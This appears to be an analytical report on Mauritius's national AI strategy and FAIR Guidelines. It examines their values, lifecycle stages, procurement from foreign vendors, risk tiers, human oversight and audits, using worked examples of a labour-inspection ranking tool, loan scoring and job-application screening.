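Hadebe and Chetty's 2025 critique for Research ICT Africa concerns the earlier strategy, which they date to "2018/2019", but their demands can still serve as a test of the new one.

Hadebe and Chetty used a framework that puts justice at the centre of AI policy. Chetty and Sey developed it in *RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry* as an alternative to copying governance models designed for high-income economies. Hadebe and Chetty derived six principles for Mauritius from it: the primacy of human rights, democratic governance, economic justice, equity and inclusion, data justice, and sustainability. They also made three practical demands.

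The first was for enforced human rights impact assessments, in which an organisation examines how a system could affect people's rights before using it. The Government of Mauritius often refers to constitutional rights in the new strategy but does not require such assessments. The closest measure is a set of templates for assessing privacy risks, which the Data Protection Commissioner is to publish. Those would cover the handling of personal data, so they might miss other harms, such as a benefits system that handles data lawfully but wrongly refuses people who write in Kreol.

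The new strategy does better on gender and disability. The literacy programme includes gender-responsive content and accessible design, learners with special needs are one of the nine groups, and accessibility is one of the ethical pillars. But Hadebe and Chetty asked for gender equity and disability support in talent development as well as in general training, and the government's plans for scholarships, fellowships and professional certificates include neither. It will also be hard to know whether the programme's inclusive measures work without figures on who takes part.

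On the environment, they wanted standard measurements of AI's ecological footprint. The government promises renewable power and energy-efficient data centres, and hopes AI will help save water and cut traffic emissions. But it sets no method for measuring AI's own electricity use, water use or emissions, so nobody could check whether the savings outweigh AI's footprint.

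## The FAIR values, and what is expected at each stage of an AI system's life

The FAIR Guidelines are based on four values that apply throughout an AI system's life. The Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation offers the document as a practical reference that each sector can adapt.

### The four values

Fairness means avoiding unjustified bias, discrimination and exclusion, and respecting equality, proportionality and "legitimate expectations", a term from administrative law for people's reliance on a public body's promises or settled practice. An organisation should consider how the system's data, model and output could affect different groups, particularly where a decision has lasting consequences. It may treat groups differently if it can justify the difference. A hospital could, for example, give older patients priority for a scan if age raises the medical risk.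 The ministry sets no statistical test of fairness and no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups, so each organisation has to choose its own measure.

Accountability means that people can trace who is responsible for a system. An organisation should know who answers for developing and deploying it, who oversees its operation and who deals with problems. The ministry also counts human oversight, explanations and ways to challenge a decision as part of accountability.

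The I in FAIR stands for both inclusiveness and integrity. Inclusiveness concerns who benefits from AI, and the ministry mentions small firms, public bodies with few resources and groups at risk of exclusion. Integrity concerns whether a system is lawful, secure, reliable and protected against misuse, and it includes data protection. An organisation can do most of what integrity requires by itself, but it has less influence over inclusiveness, which depends largely on state spending on training and shared computing.

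The ministry uses "responsibility" to mean taking care over time. After launch, an organisation should monitor the system, keep records, support audits and respond to unintended results. If the risks become unacceptable, it should change, restrict or withdraw the system. It should also consider effects that build up slowly, especially in essential services. The ministry printed the heading "Inclusiveness and Integrity" a second time above this passage, apparently by mistake, so readers who skim the headings could miss the fourth value.

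UNDP expands FAIR the same way the Guidelines do, but other sources differ. The summary at the front of the Republic of Mauritius' strategy, *AI for Mauritius*, has "Fairness, Accountable, Integrity & Inclusion and Responsibility", and the Mauritius AI Unit uses a tidier version of that wording. President Dharambeer Gokhool's foreword to the strategy and iAfrica both leave out integrity, while TechCabal lists five principles. Most of these differences are harmless, but leaving out integrity is more serious because it covers data protection and security.

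The name is also easily confused with an older, unrelated set of FAIR principles, under which research data should be Findable, Accessible, Interoperable and Reusable. The overlap may grow, because researchers have begun to apply the data principles to AI models. The Italian Institute of Technology's *Making AI More Accessible and Reusable* describes a study that sought expert agreement on how to do so. Papadiamantis, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR data principles and AI ethics*, found that AI ethics frameworks do not refer directly to the data principles, although the two fit together well on matters such as traceability. A Mauritian hospital that shares a dataset for research could therefore have reason to follow both the national guidelines and the data principles.

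### When the values conflict

The ministry expects the values to conflict at times. It asks organisations to apply them together and to settle conflicts by considering proportionality, the public interest and the context of use. Proportionality usually means that a measure should do no more harm than its purpose justifies.

Suppose a bank wants to check whether its lending software disadvantages disabled applicants, which requires knowing which applicants are disabled. Collecting that information serves fairness, while integrity means holding as little sensitive data as possible. A proportionate approach might be to ask a sample of volunteers whether they are disabled, keep their answers from the staff who decide on loans, and delete them after the test.

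The ministry does not rank the values or name anyone to settle disputes, so two careful organisations could reach opposite conclusions while both following the Guidelines. The ministry expects organisations to document their design choices and assumptions, and a written reason would at least let an auditor examine the choice.

### What the Guidelines cover

The Guidelines cover all sectors and organisations of every size, including state-owned companies, regulators, universities and vendors. They apply equally to systems built in Mauritius and systems bought abroad, and to any system whose use affects people, organisations or public interests in Mauritius. A recruitment platform that runs entirely in another country would therefore be covered if it screened Mauritian applicants.

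This scope is wider than that of the Data Protection Act, which has no effect outside Mauritius, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. A broad scope is easier to adopt in guidelines that nobody has to enforce. The scope is also unclear because the ministry does not define "AI system". A spreadsheet formula that scores housing applicants can do as much harm as a trained model, but the ministry does not say whether the Guidelines cover it.

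The ministry excludes AI for military, defence, national security and counter-terrorism purposes. It says these uses are governed by separate legal, constitutional and security frameworks, which it does not name. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose rather than who runs it, so ordinary police work remains in scope. But the boundary may be hard to draw in practice. The government's crime-analysis proposal, for instance, covers drug trafficking and "emerging threats". If the police bought such a system to study burglaries and later used it against suspected terrorists, the second use would fall outside the Guidelines. The ministry does not specify who would decide that a use was excluded, or whether anyone would have to record the decision.

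People affected by the excluded uses still have some legal protection. The UN Human Rights Council (2025) report on privacy in Mauritius calls the country's data protection system one of the most robust and comprehensive. It also says that the constitution protects people against arbitrary searches of their person or property, and that the Civil Code allows courts to act on violations of private life. But according to DataGuidance, the Data Protection Act permits exceptions for national security, defence, public security and the investigation of crime, provided that they are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The Guidelines and parts of the Act can therefore cease to apply in the same cases. As the UN report describes them, neither the constitution nor the Civil Code deals with testing a surveillance system for bias or withdrawing one that performs badly, steps that the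 Guidelines cover for uses that are not excluded.

### Who carries responsibility

The ministry calls its approach a "shared governance model" and gives five groups a role:

- Public bodies should lead by example and build the values into their decisions, purchasing and services.
- Regulators should interpret the Guidelines for their own sectors, identify sensitive uses and add AI to their existing inspections.
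- Companies should manage the risks of the systems they make, sell or use. Small firms have the same responsibility as large ones, but the ministry expects less elaborate measures from them.
- Universities should contribute research, training and independent expertise.
- Civil society groups and individuals should report how AI affects people and speak for the communities concerned.

Some regulators are better prepared for this than others. The Financial Services Commission's *Guidelines on Responsible Use of AI* had already covered finance, where firms can use AI for fraud detection, credit evaluation and high-frequency trading. Other sectors may have no comparable guidance. Civil society has the weakest position of the five groups because the ministry invites its feedback but gives it no channel for submitting it and no access to an organisation's records.

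Sharing responsibility this widely could leave nobody answerable for a particular failure. To prevent that, the ministry asks every organisation to decide who authorises each system's use, who oversees its performance, and who deals with risks, errors or harm. Professionals such as doctors and teachers also remain accountable for decisions they make with the help of AI. Ramtohul made the same point in August, telling Mauritius Times that AI "will not substitute leadership or administrative responsibility".

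### The six stages

The ministry divides an AI system's life into six stages. It accepts that not every system goes through them in order, but it wants organisations to treat governance as continuous work rather than a one-time approval.

| Stage | Questions to answer | Records to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Conception and design | Is AI a suitable solution? What harm could it do? Who owns it? | Purpose, foreseeable risks, name of the owner |
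| Data collection and preparation | Is the use of the data lawful and ethical? Are the data relevant, sound and representative? | Sources, legal basis, known gaps and biases |
| Development and testing | Does the system work in realistic conditions and for different groups? Can a person intervene? | Test results, assumptions, limitations |
| Deployment and use | Do staff understand its role? Who can step in? How will affected people know about it? | Oversight arrangements, steps for raising concerns |
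| Monitoring and adaptation | Does it still serve its purpose? Has it had unexpected effects? | Performance, incidents, complaints, corrections, updates |
| Decommissioning or withdrawal | Should it stop? What will happen to the data and the service? | Reasons for the decision, treatment of the data, replacement plan |

The ministry lists many of these records without tying them to a stage, so the table places each one at the stage when an organisation would first need it. The level of detail in the records should depend on the system's risk.

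To illustrate the stages, suppose a labour ministry has too few inspectors to visit every workplace. It wants software that ranks workplaces by how likely they are to have a serious safety breach. Inspectors will still make the visits and decide on any penalty.

At the conception stage, the labour ministry should ask whether it needs AI at all. A simple rule, such as visiting every site that had an accident in the past two years, might work nearly as well and would be easier to explain. If the ministry prefers AI, it should write down a narrow purpose, stating that the tool ranks sites for visits and has no part in setting fines. The chief inspector would make a better owner than the head of IT, because the main risks concern inspections. A dangerous site might wait months for a visit because the tool ranked it low, while a safe one might receive repeated visits.

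#### Data for the inspection tool

The data stage is harder. Past inspection reports are the obvious source, but they describe only the places inspectors chose to visit. If inspectors went mostly to large building sites, the records will contain many breaches there and almost none in small workshops. A model trained on those records may reflect where inspectors used to go rather than where workers are in danger. The ministry asks organisations to consider such historical patterns and to document gaps in the data. The labour ministry could add accident reports and hospital records, but combining them would take work because, as Ramtohul told Mauritius Times, institutions' databases and procedures differ.

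Personal data also bring legal duties under *The Data Protection Act 2017* (2017), which has sections on records of processing, impact assessments and transfers abroad. According to the Global CBPR Forum's *Mauritius Annex A*, organisations must keep a record of their processing and assess the impact of high-risk operations, and people have a right not to be subject to an automated individual decision. Digital Watch's *Mauritius’s Data Protection Act 2017* explains that the Act also covers paper files in a structured filing system, so it could apply to old accident reports that have not been scanned.

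Much of the data about a workplace, such as its floor area or the age of its machines, is not personal, and the Act does not cover it. Errors in that data could still send inspectors to the wrong place. The Guidelines go further than the Act because the ministry's expectations on quality and relevance apply to all data an AI system uses.

The ministry also asks organisations to judge whether a lawful use of data is appropriate. For example, using workers' confidential complaints would probably improve the inspection tool. But if a workplace rose to the top of the list the day after a complaint, the employer might guess who had complained, and other workers would then keep quiet. The labour ministry could reduce this risk by handling complaints outside the tool.

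#### From testing to withdrawal

For the testing stage, the ministry recommends realistic conditions and a comparison of results across relevant groups. The labour ministry could train the tool on older inspections, have it rank the workplaces that inspectors visited last year, and compare the ranking with the breaches they found. It should do this separately for large and small employers, for different industries and for different districts. A single accuracy figure would not be enough, because it would not show how many of the errors were missed dangers, which could kill a worker, and how many were needless visits, which take up an employer's morning.

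At deployment, inspectors need to know that the list is a recommendation and that they may depart from it. Each entry should give the main reasons for its rank, such as two recent accidents, so that an inspector can spot a mistake. Employers should know that the labour ministry uses AI to plan visits. Telling them exactly how the tool weighs each factor could help some avoid inspection, for instance by not reporting accidents. The FAIR Guidelines allow limits on transparency in such cases, but the organisation should still give the best explanation it can.

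The original data problem can return in a new form during monitoring. If inspectors visit only the workplaces the tool ranks highest, it will appear to be right because nobody checks the rest. One remedy is to choose some visits at random. If inspectors find serious breaches in 30% of the highest-ranked workplaces and in 5% of those chosen at random, the tool is directing them well. If the figures were 30% and 28%, it would be adding almost nothing.

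The labour ministry should also watch for changes in how its staff use the tool. If officials began to consult the ranking when setting fines, they would be using it for a purpose that nobody had tested. Under the Guidelines, a change of purpose should prompt a review of who is accountable, and is also a sign that a system may need closer control.

The ministry gives four grounds for withdrawing a system: it no longer serves its purpose, the organisation can no longer control the risks, the law or policy changes, or a better alternative appears. Inspections cannot stop when the tool does, so the labour ministry would need another way to plan them from the first day. It would also have to decide what to keep. An employer contesting an inspection may want to know why it took place, which is a reason to keep the rankings, but *The Data Protection Act 2017* includes a duty to destroy personal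 data. The labour ministry could serve both aims by keeping the rankings and their reasons and removing the names of injured workers.

#### General-purpose AI

The stages suit a single-purpose tool better than a general-purpose chatbot. The first stage involves establishing what a system is for, but a chatbot has no fixed purpose until somebody uses it. One official may use it to correct spelling and another to summarise an appeal against a refused benefit. A separate chapter covers generative AI and "agentic" systems, which can act with some independence. In it, the ministry warns of unreliable or fabricated content and unclear ownership of the output, and holds organisations and individuals responsible for how they use that output.

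An organisation can adapt the stages by treating each use as a separate system, testing the uses it allows and forbidding the rest until someone has examined them. Agentic systems also need limits on what they may do without approval. In September 2026, Gleb Tsipursky argued for explicit rules on when AI may act in the Mauritius Times article *Mauritius Needs an AI Decision-Rights Map Before It Scales*. The Guidelines contain the principle behind such rules, describing human approval before an automated action as one form of oversight, but they leave each organisation to decide which actions require it.

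### Buying AI from abroad

The hypothetical labour ministry would probably buy its inspection tool. The Guidelines expect a significant share of the AI systems used in Mauritius to come from outside vendors, through direct purchase, existing software platforms or outsourced services. By the time a buyer gets involved, the first three stages are usually largely over. The vendor has already chosen the design, collected the training data and tested the system, perhaps in a country with different industries and safety rules. Purchasing is therefore the buyer's best opportunity to find out what happened in those stages, and to refuse the system if the answers are poor.

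An organisation that buys and deploys an AI system is still responsible for understanding how it should work, overseeing its use and dealing with any harm. The ministry adds that organisations should not use contracts to shift responsibility to someone else. A vendor could agree to pay the labour ministry's costs if the tool failed, but the labour ministry would still have to answer to workers for the missed inspections.

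#### Checks and contract terms

Before buying, an organisation should carry out checks in proportion to the risk. The ministry suggests five subjects:

- what the system is for and where its limits lie;
- where its data come from and how the vendor handles them;
- how people can oversee it;
- its known risks, biases and constraints;
- whether the vendor is able to support transparency and accountability.

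For the inspection tool, the second subject should lead to the question of which country's workplaces the vendor's training data came from. A model trained on data from heavy industry in Europe might work poorly in Mauritian textile factories or hotels.

The ministry also suggests contract terms covering each side's role in oversight and support, the vendor's duty to provide information and cooperate, the reporting and repair of faults, changes to the system, and termination if the buyer cannot manage the risks. The term on changes is especially important for AI because a vendor can replace the model behind a product without altering anything the user sees, and the buyer's test results would then be for the old model. A useful clause would require notice of each significant update and let the buyer repeat its tests before the update takes effect. The right to terminate is of limited value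 unless the buyer can take its data and records away in a usable form.

If a vendor stores or processes data abroad, the buyer should make sure that the data stays protected there. The ministry also asks buyers to consider how much they would depend on the vendor and which country's law would apply in a dispute.

#### What a foreign vendor will reveal

The ministry wants vendors to explain at a suitable level how a system reaches its results, which factors matter most and where the uncertainties lie, but it does not ask them to disclose source code, algorithms or models. For an audit, it suggests that reviewers could examine documents, test results or the system's behaviour under confidential conditions. A large vendor can probably easily supply product documents, a general description of its data and an update history. It is much less likely to supply its full training data, and a Mauritian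 public body may be too small a customer to change a global company's standard terms.

The buyer would often learn more from a trial on local data than from any of these documents. The labour ministry could give each bidder the same set of old inspection records with the results removed, ask for a ranking, and compare the rankings with what inspectors had found. This requires no access to the vendor's secrets. It would show how many mistakes a system makes and which workplaces they affect, but not why it makes them. The buyer could repeat the trial after every update.

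TechCabal reports that foreign providers must appoint a representative based in Mauritius who can be held accountable for results, but the Guidelines contain no such requirement. A buyer that wants a local contact therefore has to ask for one in the contract.

Choosing a local supplier would not always remove the dependence on foreign companies. The Mauritius AI Unit built a small prototype of DIVA, the planned virtual assistant, to answer questions about the Digital Transformation Blueprint, the strategy and the Guidelines. The official DIVA is a separate purchase. The prototype sends its questions to a model owned by Anthropic and runs on Cloudflare's network, and both companies are American. The unit has published a description of how the prototype's documents, instructions to the model and security filters fit together. It controls all of these, but not how Anthropic trains the model.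 A Mauritian firm that sold a similar product to a ministry would have the same dependence, so the ministry would have to ask about the firm's suppliers as well as the firm.

Strict purchasing checks can also work against inclusiveness. A multinational has lawyers and compliance staff to fill in long questionnaires, while a Mauritian start-up may have neither. The ministry recommends checks in proportion to risk partly because it wants public purchasing to support local and emerging suppliers. Standard questions and contract clauses would lower costs for both sides, and the purchasing guidelines planned in the strategy could include such clauses. Without them, each public body has to draft its own and negotiate alone.

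## How the FAIR Guidelines sort AI systems by risk

The FAIR Guidelines are risk-based, so an organisation has to judge a system's risk before it can tell what the Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation expects.

### Risk and its five factors

The ministry defines AI risk as "the likelihood and severity of harm" that may come from designing, deploying or using a system. A rare error can be a serious risk if its effects would be disastrous. Harms include injury and lost money, as well as damage to people's rights, discrimination, loss of access to essential services and loss of trust in institutions.

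Risk depends on how people use a system as well as on the technology. At a congress of human resources professionals in August 2026, Ramtohul warned that entering a promotion letter with an employee's name and salary into an AI platform without a suitable licence could expose that information, allAfrica reported. The ministry gives help with writing as an example of a low-risk use, but the salary data makes this use riskier.

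The ministry asks organisations and regulators to consider five factors:

- impact on people: whether the system influences rights, opportunities, access to services or major life outcomes;
- autonomy: how far the system decides by itself, and whether a person can override it;
- scale: how many people the system affects, and how often the organisation uses it;
- reversibility: how easily someone can correct an error or undo its effects;
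- sensitivity of data: whether the system handles personal, financial, health or other sensitive data.

The ministry does not explain how these factors relate to its definition, but the link is fairly clear for most of them. Impact and reversibility affect the severity of harm. Autonomy affects its likelihood, because a person who checks the output may catch a mistake in time. Scale is harder to classify, because doubling the number of applicants a system assesses doubles the number of people the organisation should expect to harm without changing each applicant's chance of harm.

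The ministry gives the factors no scores or weights and sets no thresholds between risk levels. No single factor determines the level. The organisation should consider the overall effect and use professional judgement.

Under the ministry's approach, two careful assessors can reach different answers about the same system. A points system would be more consistent, but it could produce absurd results that the ministry's approach avoids. If an assessor scored each factor from 1 to 5 and treated any total below 10 as low risk, a system with the highest possible impact and the lowest score on everything else would total 9 and count as low risk. The ministry leaves operational tools to the AI Playbook, a separate handbook, which could make assessments more consistent by providing a more detailed method.

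### The four tiers

The ministry describes four "indicative" tiers of risk:

| Tier | What defines it | Some of the ministry's examples | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Errors have minor effects and are easy to correct | Sorting emails, suggesting grammar, translating, planning tasks | Basic records, openness about the use of AI and its limits, routine supervision |
| Medium | The system has noticeable effects, but people remain involved and can usually correct the outcome | Screening job applications, prioritising cases or inspections, supporting loan assessments in which a human makes the final decision | A written risk assessment, tests before launch, clear responsibility, a way to override the system, monitoring |
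| High | Errors, bias or misuse could cause significant harm, loss of rights or exclusion from essential services | Eligibility for benefits or housing, access to education or employment, credit assessment, medical diagnosis, inspection and enforcement | Formal approval, more thorough tests and records, stronger oversight, review and redress, continuous monitoring |
| Unacceptable | The use may be inappropriate whatever its benefits | Mass surveillance, manipulation, intentional discrimination | None listed; the ministry leaves these uses to law and policy |

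The safeguards in the table come from three partly overlapping passages in the Guidelines. Formal approval for high-risk systems appears in only one of them, and review and redress in another. The ministry does not specify who should give the approval, so it could come from an organisation's own management or from a regulator.

The machine-readable copy on the Mauritius AI Unit's page adds to the confusion because some paragraphs are out of order. A summary of safeguards for the low, medium and high tiers interrupts the passage on unacceptable uses, so a reader could wrongly conclude that "robust safeguards" make mass surveillance acceptable. Elsewhere, the ministry says that some uses may be unacceptable regardless of the level of oversight.

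The tiers have no legal force, unlike those in the European Union's AI Act. The ministry says they help people think about impact and "do not create legal classifications or prohibitions". One hospital could rate a diagnostic tool as high risk and another could rate the same tool as medium risk, and neither rating would break a rule.

#### What "unacceptable" means

The Guidelines do not prohibit AI systems in the unacceptable tier. The ministry says that decisions to restrict or ban a use belong to "law, policy and competent authorities" and should follow democratic and legal processes. This is reasonable, because Parliament has not voted on the Guidelines, but it makes them least useful for the most dangerous systems. They list mass surveillance as a concern, for example, but include no instruction to stop and no safeguards for an organisation that goes ahead with it.

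The ministry gives five examples of uses that may be unacceptable. Three concern the system's purpose: mass surveillance, manipulation that undermines people's free choice, and intentional discrimination on prohibited grounds. Better supervision would not make any of these acceptable. The other two depend on missing protections: using AI for irreversible or highly consequential decisions without meaningful human involvement or a way to have them reviewed, and using AI without adequate safeguards where errors could seriously harm people's safety, dignity or rights. An organisation could take a system out of these two categories by adding the protections, although the system would probably still be high risk.

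Kwet Ng told Sivaramen that smart-city systems with facial recognition already operate in Mauritius without a comprehensive legal framework, and called this the area of highest risk for the state. The Guidelines do not assign anyone to decide whether these systems amount to "indiscriminate or continuous mass surveillance", which would require examining what the cameras record, how long the operator keeps the images and who can search them.

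### When a system needs closer control

Escalation means giving a system more scrutiny and control because its possible impact has grown. The ministry lists six triggers:

- the organisation uses AI in decisions about rights, eligibility or access to essential services;
- the system becomes more autonomous and has little human oversight;
- a large deployment affects significant numbers of people;
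- the system uses sensitive or high-risk data;
- its purpose, scope or performance changes materially;
- credible evidence of harm, bias or misuse appears.

The first four triggers repeat risk factors, and the last two cover changes and problems that may appear after launch. The remaining risk factor, reversibility, is not a trigger, so an organisation that stopped allowing appeals against a decision would have to recognise the added risk itself.

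A system's tier depends on more than one factor, but any one trigger is enough for escalation. For example, the ministry lists a hospital system that allocates appointments as medium-risk. If that system uses patients' health records, it also meets the trigger for sensitive data from its first day. The ministry does not specify whether such a system should move to the high tier or stay in the medium tier with extra controls.

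Escalation "does not imply prohibition", and the ministry leaves detailed requirements to later policies, guidance and laws. An organisation would probably repeat its risk assessment and choose from the controls for higher-risk systems, such as more senior approval or more frequent checks. Suppose a council's chatbot gives out office hours, and residents begin asking it whether they qualify for housing. The council could block those questions, pass them to an official, or test the chatbot's answers against the housing rules before letting it continue to answer them.

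The Guidelines set no deadline for escalation and do not ask organisations to notify a regulator. The manager who chose the system might therefore be the only person to review it. In his September article in Mauritius Times, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky recommends that organisations decide in advance who can stop a system, who decides when a professional disagrees with its output, and what evidence should trigger escalation.

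### What counts as human oversight

A person can oversee an AI system by reviewing its recommendations, approving an action before the system carries it out, or supervising the system as it runs. The ministry expects little active intervention in low-risk systems. For medium- and high-risk systems, people should be able to intervene meaningfully, and the organisation should be able to record and review each intervention.

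Oversight should be "meaningful rather than symbolic", and the person responsible needs authority, competence and information. For example, an official who checks an AI system's recommendations on disability benefits has authority if she can reject a recommendation or suspend the system. She has competence if she understands what the system does and where it tends to fail, and information if she can see the applicant's medical evidence as well as the recommendation. If she lacks any of these, her signature on the decision adds little protection.

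The ministry does not mention time, which matters as much. An official with two minutes for each case cannot read the medical evidence, even if she has access to it.

Tsipursky similarly criticises the phrase "human in the loop", which he thinks gives reviewers too little guidance. A quick look may be enough for an internal draft, but someone reviewing a benefits or hiring decision may need to compare the output with independent records or professional standards. He also warns that people who stop doing the underlying work can become supervisors in name only. He suggests that employers identify the skills staff must keep practising without AI and test those skills periodically. The ministry asks for competent supervisors but does not suggest how to maintain their skills.

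Buying a system from a vendor makes oversight harder. FSC Mauritius' *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Financial Services* (2025) points out that insurers often have limited access to a vendor's code or information about where the training data came from. The commission therefore suggests further protections, including backup systems, automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of the AI, and "kill switches" that turn it off under conditions set in advance. For example, even if nobody at an insurer understood the model, the insurer could have its claims system stop if the share of rejected claims doubled in a day.

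### Records, explanations and audits

The ministry expects more detailed records for riskier systems but does not give a separate checklist for each tier.

A short note and a notice to users would probably be enough for a low-risk system, where the ministry wants organisations to avoid "excessive formality". A medium-risk system needs a written risk assessment, a defined oversight procedure and some explanation of how it produces its results. A high-risk system needs "robust and auditable records", and its explanations should be good enough for someone to challenge and correct a decision.

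The ministry distinguishes explainability from understandability. A system is explainable if an organisation can meaningfully describe how it was developed, how it works and how it affects outcomes. The explanation is understandable if it is clear to the person who needs it, so one system may need several explanations. For example, a person refused a loan needs the main reasons for the refusal, while a regulator may want to know how often the system makes mistakes with different groups of applicants.

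To make a system auditable, an organisation should be able to trace important decisions and changes, identify the data sources and model versions it used, and reconstruct how the system reached a particular result. None of this requires source code. For example, an auditor could resubmit a refused loan application with only the applicant's address changed. If the system approved it, the address must have affected the result. The test works only on the version of the model that made the original decision, so the lender needs a record of that version and continued access to it.

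Ng would go further by creating an AI regulator that could inspect source code. If a person showed apparent harm and that an AI system was involved, the burden of proof would shift to the defendant. But Ng told Sivaramen that a full explanation may be technically impossible for complex neural networks. He would accept a statement of the main factors behind a decision, which is close to what the ministry asks for. Access to code would help an investigator find programming errors, but it would often reveal little about bias, because a trained model's behaviour comes largely from its data.

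### Generative and agentic systems

The ministry's chapter on generative and agentic AI covers systems that produce content such as text, images or code, and systems that take actions. It also covers foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks.

Systems of these kinds often share features that make them harder to govern. People use them in many settings, they depend on large and varied datasets, and they can produce large amounts of content. Their output is also probabilistic, so the same question can produce different answers. One successful test therefore proves little, and an organisation may need to keep the original answer because it might not be able to reproduce it.

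As elsewhere, the ministry matches formal controls to risk. Internal productivity tools and creative experiments may need few controls, while uses that affect rights, access to services, public information or institutional decisions need more. The ministry says organisations should not use these systems in high-impact settings "without adequate understanding of their limitations and risks".

Some Mauritian lenders may already be doing this. Ng told Sivaramen that some financial institutions claim to use AI to grant credit, although chatbots are poorly suited to the task. He did not name any, and he has a commercial interest because he designs predictive credit-scoring systems for banks.

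#### Systems that act on their own

The chapter is much less specific about agentic systems. The ministry notes their "increasing degrees of autonomy" and asks for appropriate human oversight. It does not discuss which actions a system should be free to take, how much money it may spend, which records it may change, or what should happen when several agents work together.

IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, addresses these risks more directly in its guidance on agents. It gives the examples of an agent that updates a customer database and one that makes a payment, and warns that outcomes become less predictable when several agents interact. IMDA wants humans to remain accountable but accepts that continuous oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale".

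Suppose a retailer's AI agent takes 2,000 actions a day while handling refunds. If a person spent one minute approving each action, each day's approvals would take more than 33 hours, the work of at least four full-time employees. The retailer could instead let the agent read messages and draft replies without approval, require approval for refunds above a certain amount, and cap total daily refunds.

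Reversibility and impact help show where such limits should lie. For example, an employee can delete a bad draft, but the retailer may never recover a mistaken payment. The tiers are less useful because they classify a whole system, while an agent's risk varies from one action to the next. Tsipursky's scheme in Mauritius Times suits agents better because it sorts tasks into four categories: those AI may do with routine monitoring, those where it may recommend an action for a person to approve, those whose output needs independent verification, and those that people must decide themselves. The government will face the same choice with DIVA, its planned virtual assistant, if it lets the assistant submit applications as well as answer questions.

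### Two tools that fit two tiers

Some of the ministry's examples for the medium and high tiers overlap. A loan-scoring tool is medium risk if a human makes the final decision, but systems "used in credit assessment" are high risk. Software that screens job applications is medium risk, but systems that affect access to employment are high risk. The labour ministry's inspection tool in the earlier example could also fall into either tier, because the medium tier includes tools that prioritise inspections and the high tier includes AI used in inspection.

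One way to resolve the overlap would be to treat every system as medium risk if a human makes the final decision. The ministry's other examples rule this out. The high tier includes systems that merely "support or inform" medical diagnosis, where a doctor still decides, and its description covers recommendations as well as decisions. An organisation therefore has to go back to the five factors:

| Factor | Loan-scoring tool | Job-application screener |
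|---|---|---|
| Impact on people | Can affect whether someone buys a home or starts a business | Can affect someone's income and career |
| Autonomy | Depends on how closely loan officers examine the score | Depends on whether anyone reads the applications the tool rejects |
| Scale | Varies with the lender | Varies with the employer |
| Reversibility | Moderate: the applicant can try another lender but may lose the home in the meantime | Poor: the employer will usually have filled the post |
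| Sensitivity of data | High: income, debts and payment history | Usually lower, unless applications contain health or similar information |

#### The loan-scoring tool

Suppose a small lender uses an AI tool to make recommendations on 600 loan applications a year. Its loan officer handles two or three each working day and departs from the tool's recommendation in 90 cases, or 15%. The tool's impact and use of sensitive data are reasons to rate it high risk, while the small scale and the officer's active role are reasons to rate it medium risk. Medium is a reasonable choice, but the lender should still give the tool extra attention because it uses sensitive data and affects people's eligibility for a loan, which are both escalation triggers.

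Now suppose a large lender uses the same tool for 60,000 applications a year, and its officers depart from the recommendation in only 120 cases, or 0.2%. A human still makes every final decision. But if the tool wrongly recommends refusal for 2% of applicants, it makes that mistake for 1,200 people a year at the large lender and 12 at the small one. The large lender's officers are also much less likely to correct these mistakes, because they rarely disagree with the tool.

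The low number of overrides could mean that the tool is very good or that the officers approve its recommendations without much thought. The lender could find out which by asking officers to assess 500 applications without seeing the tool's recommendations. If they disagreed with the tool on only one application, or 0.2%, the low override rate would be no cause for concern. If they disagreed on 60, or 12%, that would correspond to about 7,200 applications a year, compared with 120 actual overrides. The officers would not always be right, but the gap would show that they usually follow the tool even when their own assessment would differ. The high tier would then be the better choice.

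The Guidelines are unclear about cases that fall between these. If a lender had 6,000 applications and overrides in 3% of them, one assessor might stress that the officers do use their discretion, while another might stress that a family can lose its home because of a refusal. Both could use the five factors to support their view.

The type of data a lender uses could also change the system's risk tier. Ng told Sivaramen that lenders could use psychometric tests, mobile phone behaviour and transaction records to assess the roughly 30% of adults who have no conventional credit history. This could give more people access to loans, but the data is more intrusive, and a loan officer would find it hard to judge whether someone's phone use indicates an ability to repay. Ng also warns that models trained on past lending could exclude poorer, rural and Creole applicants. With such data, even the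 small lender would have good reason to choose the high tier.

Lenders outside banking can also consult the guidance from FSC Mauritius. For critical decisions, the commission expects board members or senior managers to understand the risks and limits of the AI their firm uses. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding but "material to supervisory expectations". A lender that expects questions from its supervisor would be wise to choose the higher tier when in doubt.

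#### The job-application screener

Suppose a small hotel uses an AI tool to rank 80 applications for a job, and the manager reads them all. The tool fits the medium-risk tier because the manager can still notice a good candidate it ranks last. However, losing a job opportunity is as serious for each applicant as it would be at a larger employer.

A hotel group receives 5,000 job applications a year. Its screening tool passes 250 to the recruiters, who hire 50 people and reject the other 200. Nobody reads the remaining 4,750, so the tool alone makes 96% of the group's 4,950 rejections. It is in effect fully automatic for most applicants, even though a human makes every decision to hire and the recruiters turn down 80% of the candidates it recommends. The group should therefore treat it as high risk.

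The group's override figures would not show this, because they cover only the applications that recruiters see. Recruiters could also read 100 rejected applications, chosen at random. If they would have shortlisted six of them, the tool may be rejecting about 285 suitable people a year. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be between about 100 and 600, but even the lower figure would justify a change. The group could have the tool pass on more applications, or limit it to checking fixed requirements such as a driving licence.

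Applicants are unlikely to discover the problem. Ng told Sivaramen that AI will filter job applications before any human reads them. Ng also said that the average Mauritian does not know when AI is influencing an important decision and has no meaningful way to challenge it. Telling applicants about the screener would help, and offering a human review on request would help more. The ministry lists review and redress among the safeguards for high-risk systems but not for medium-risk ones, so the choice of tier could affect whether a rejected applicant can have the decision reviewed. However, the FAIR value of accountability calls for review and redress wherever AI influences decisions about people.

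#### Who decides the level of risk

The ministry writes that controls should match the "assessed level of risk to be defined by a competent authority", but does not name the authority. It is also unclear whether the authority would define the levels once for everybody or assess each system separately, which would require far more staff. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the ministry expects organisations to carry out and review their own risk assessments.

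Sector regulators are the most likely to identify high-risk uses, because the ministry expects them to do so in their fields. The Financial Services Commission and the Bank of Mauritius could do this for lending. Recruitment is more difficult because none of the five regulators listed in the strategy oversees hiring across the economy, and the Data Protection Commissioner could examine only how an employer handles applicants' data. The proposed National AI Council could fill this gap once the government sets it up.

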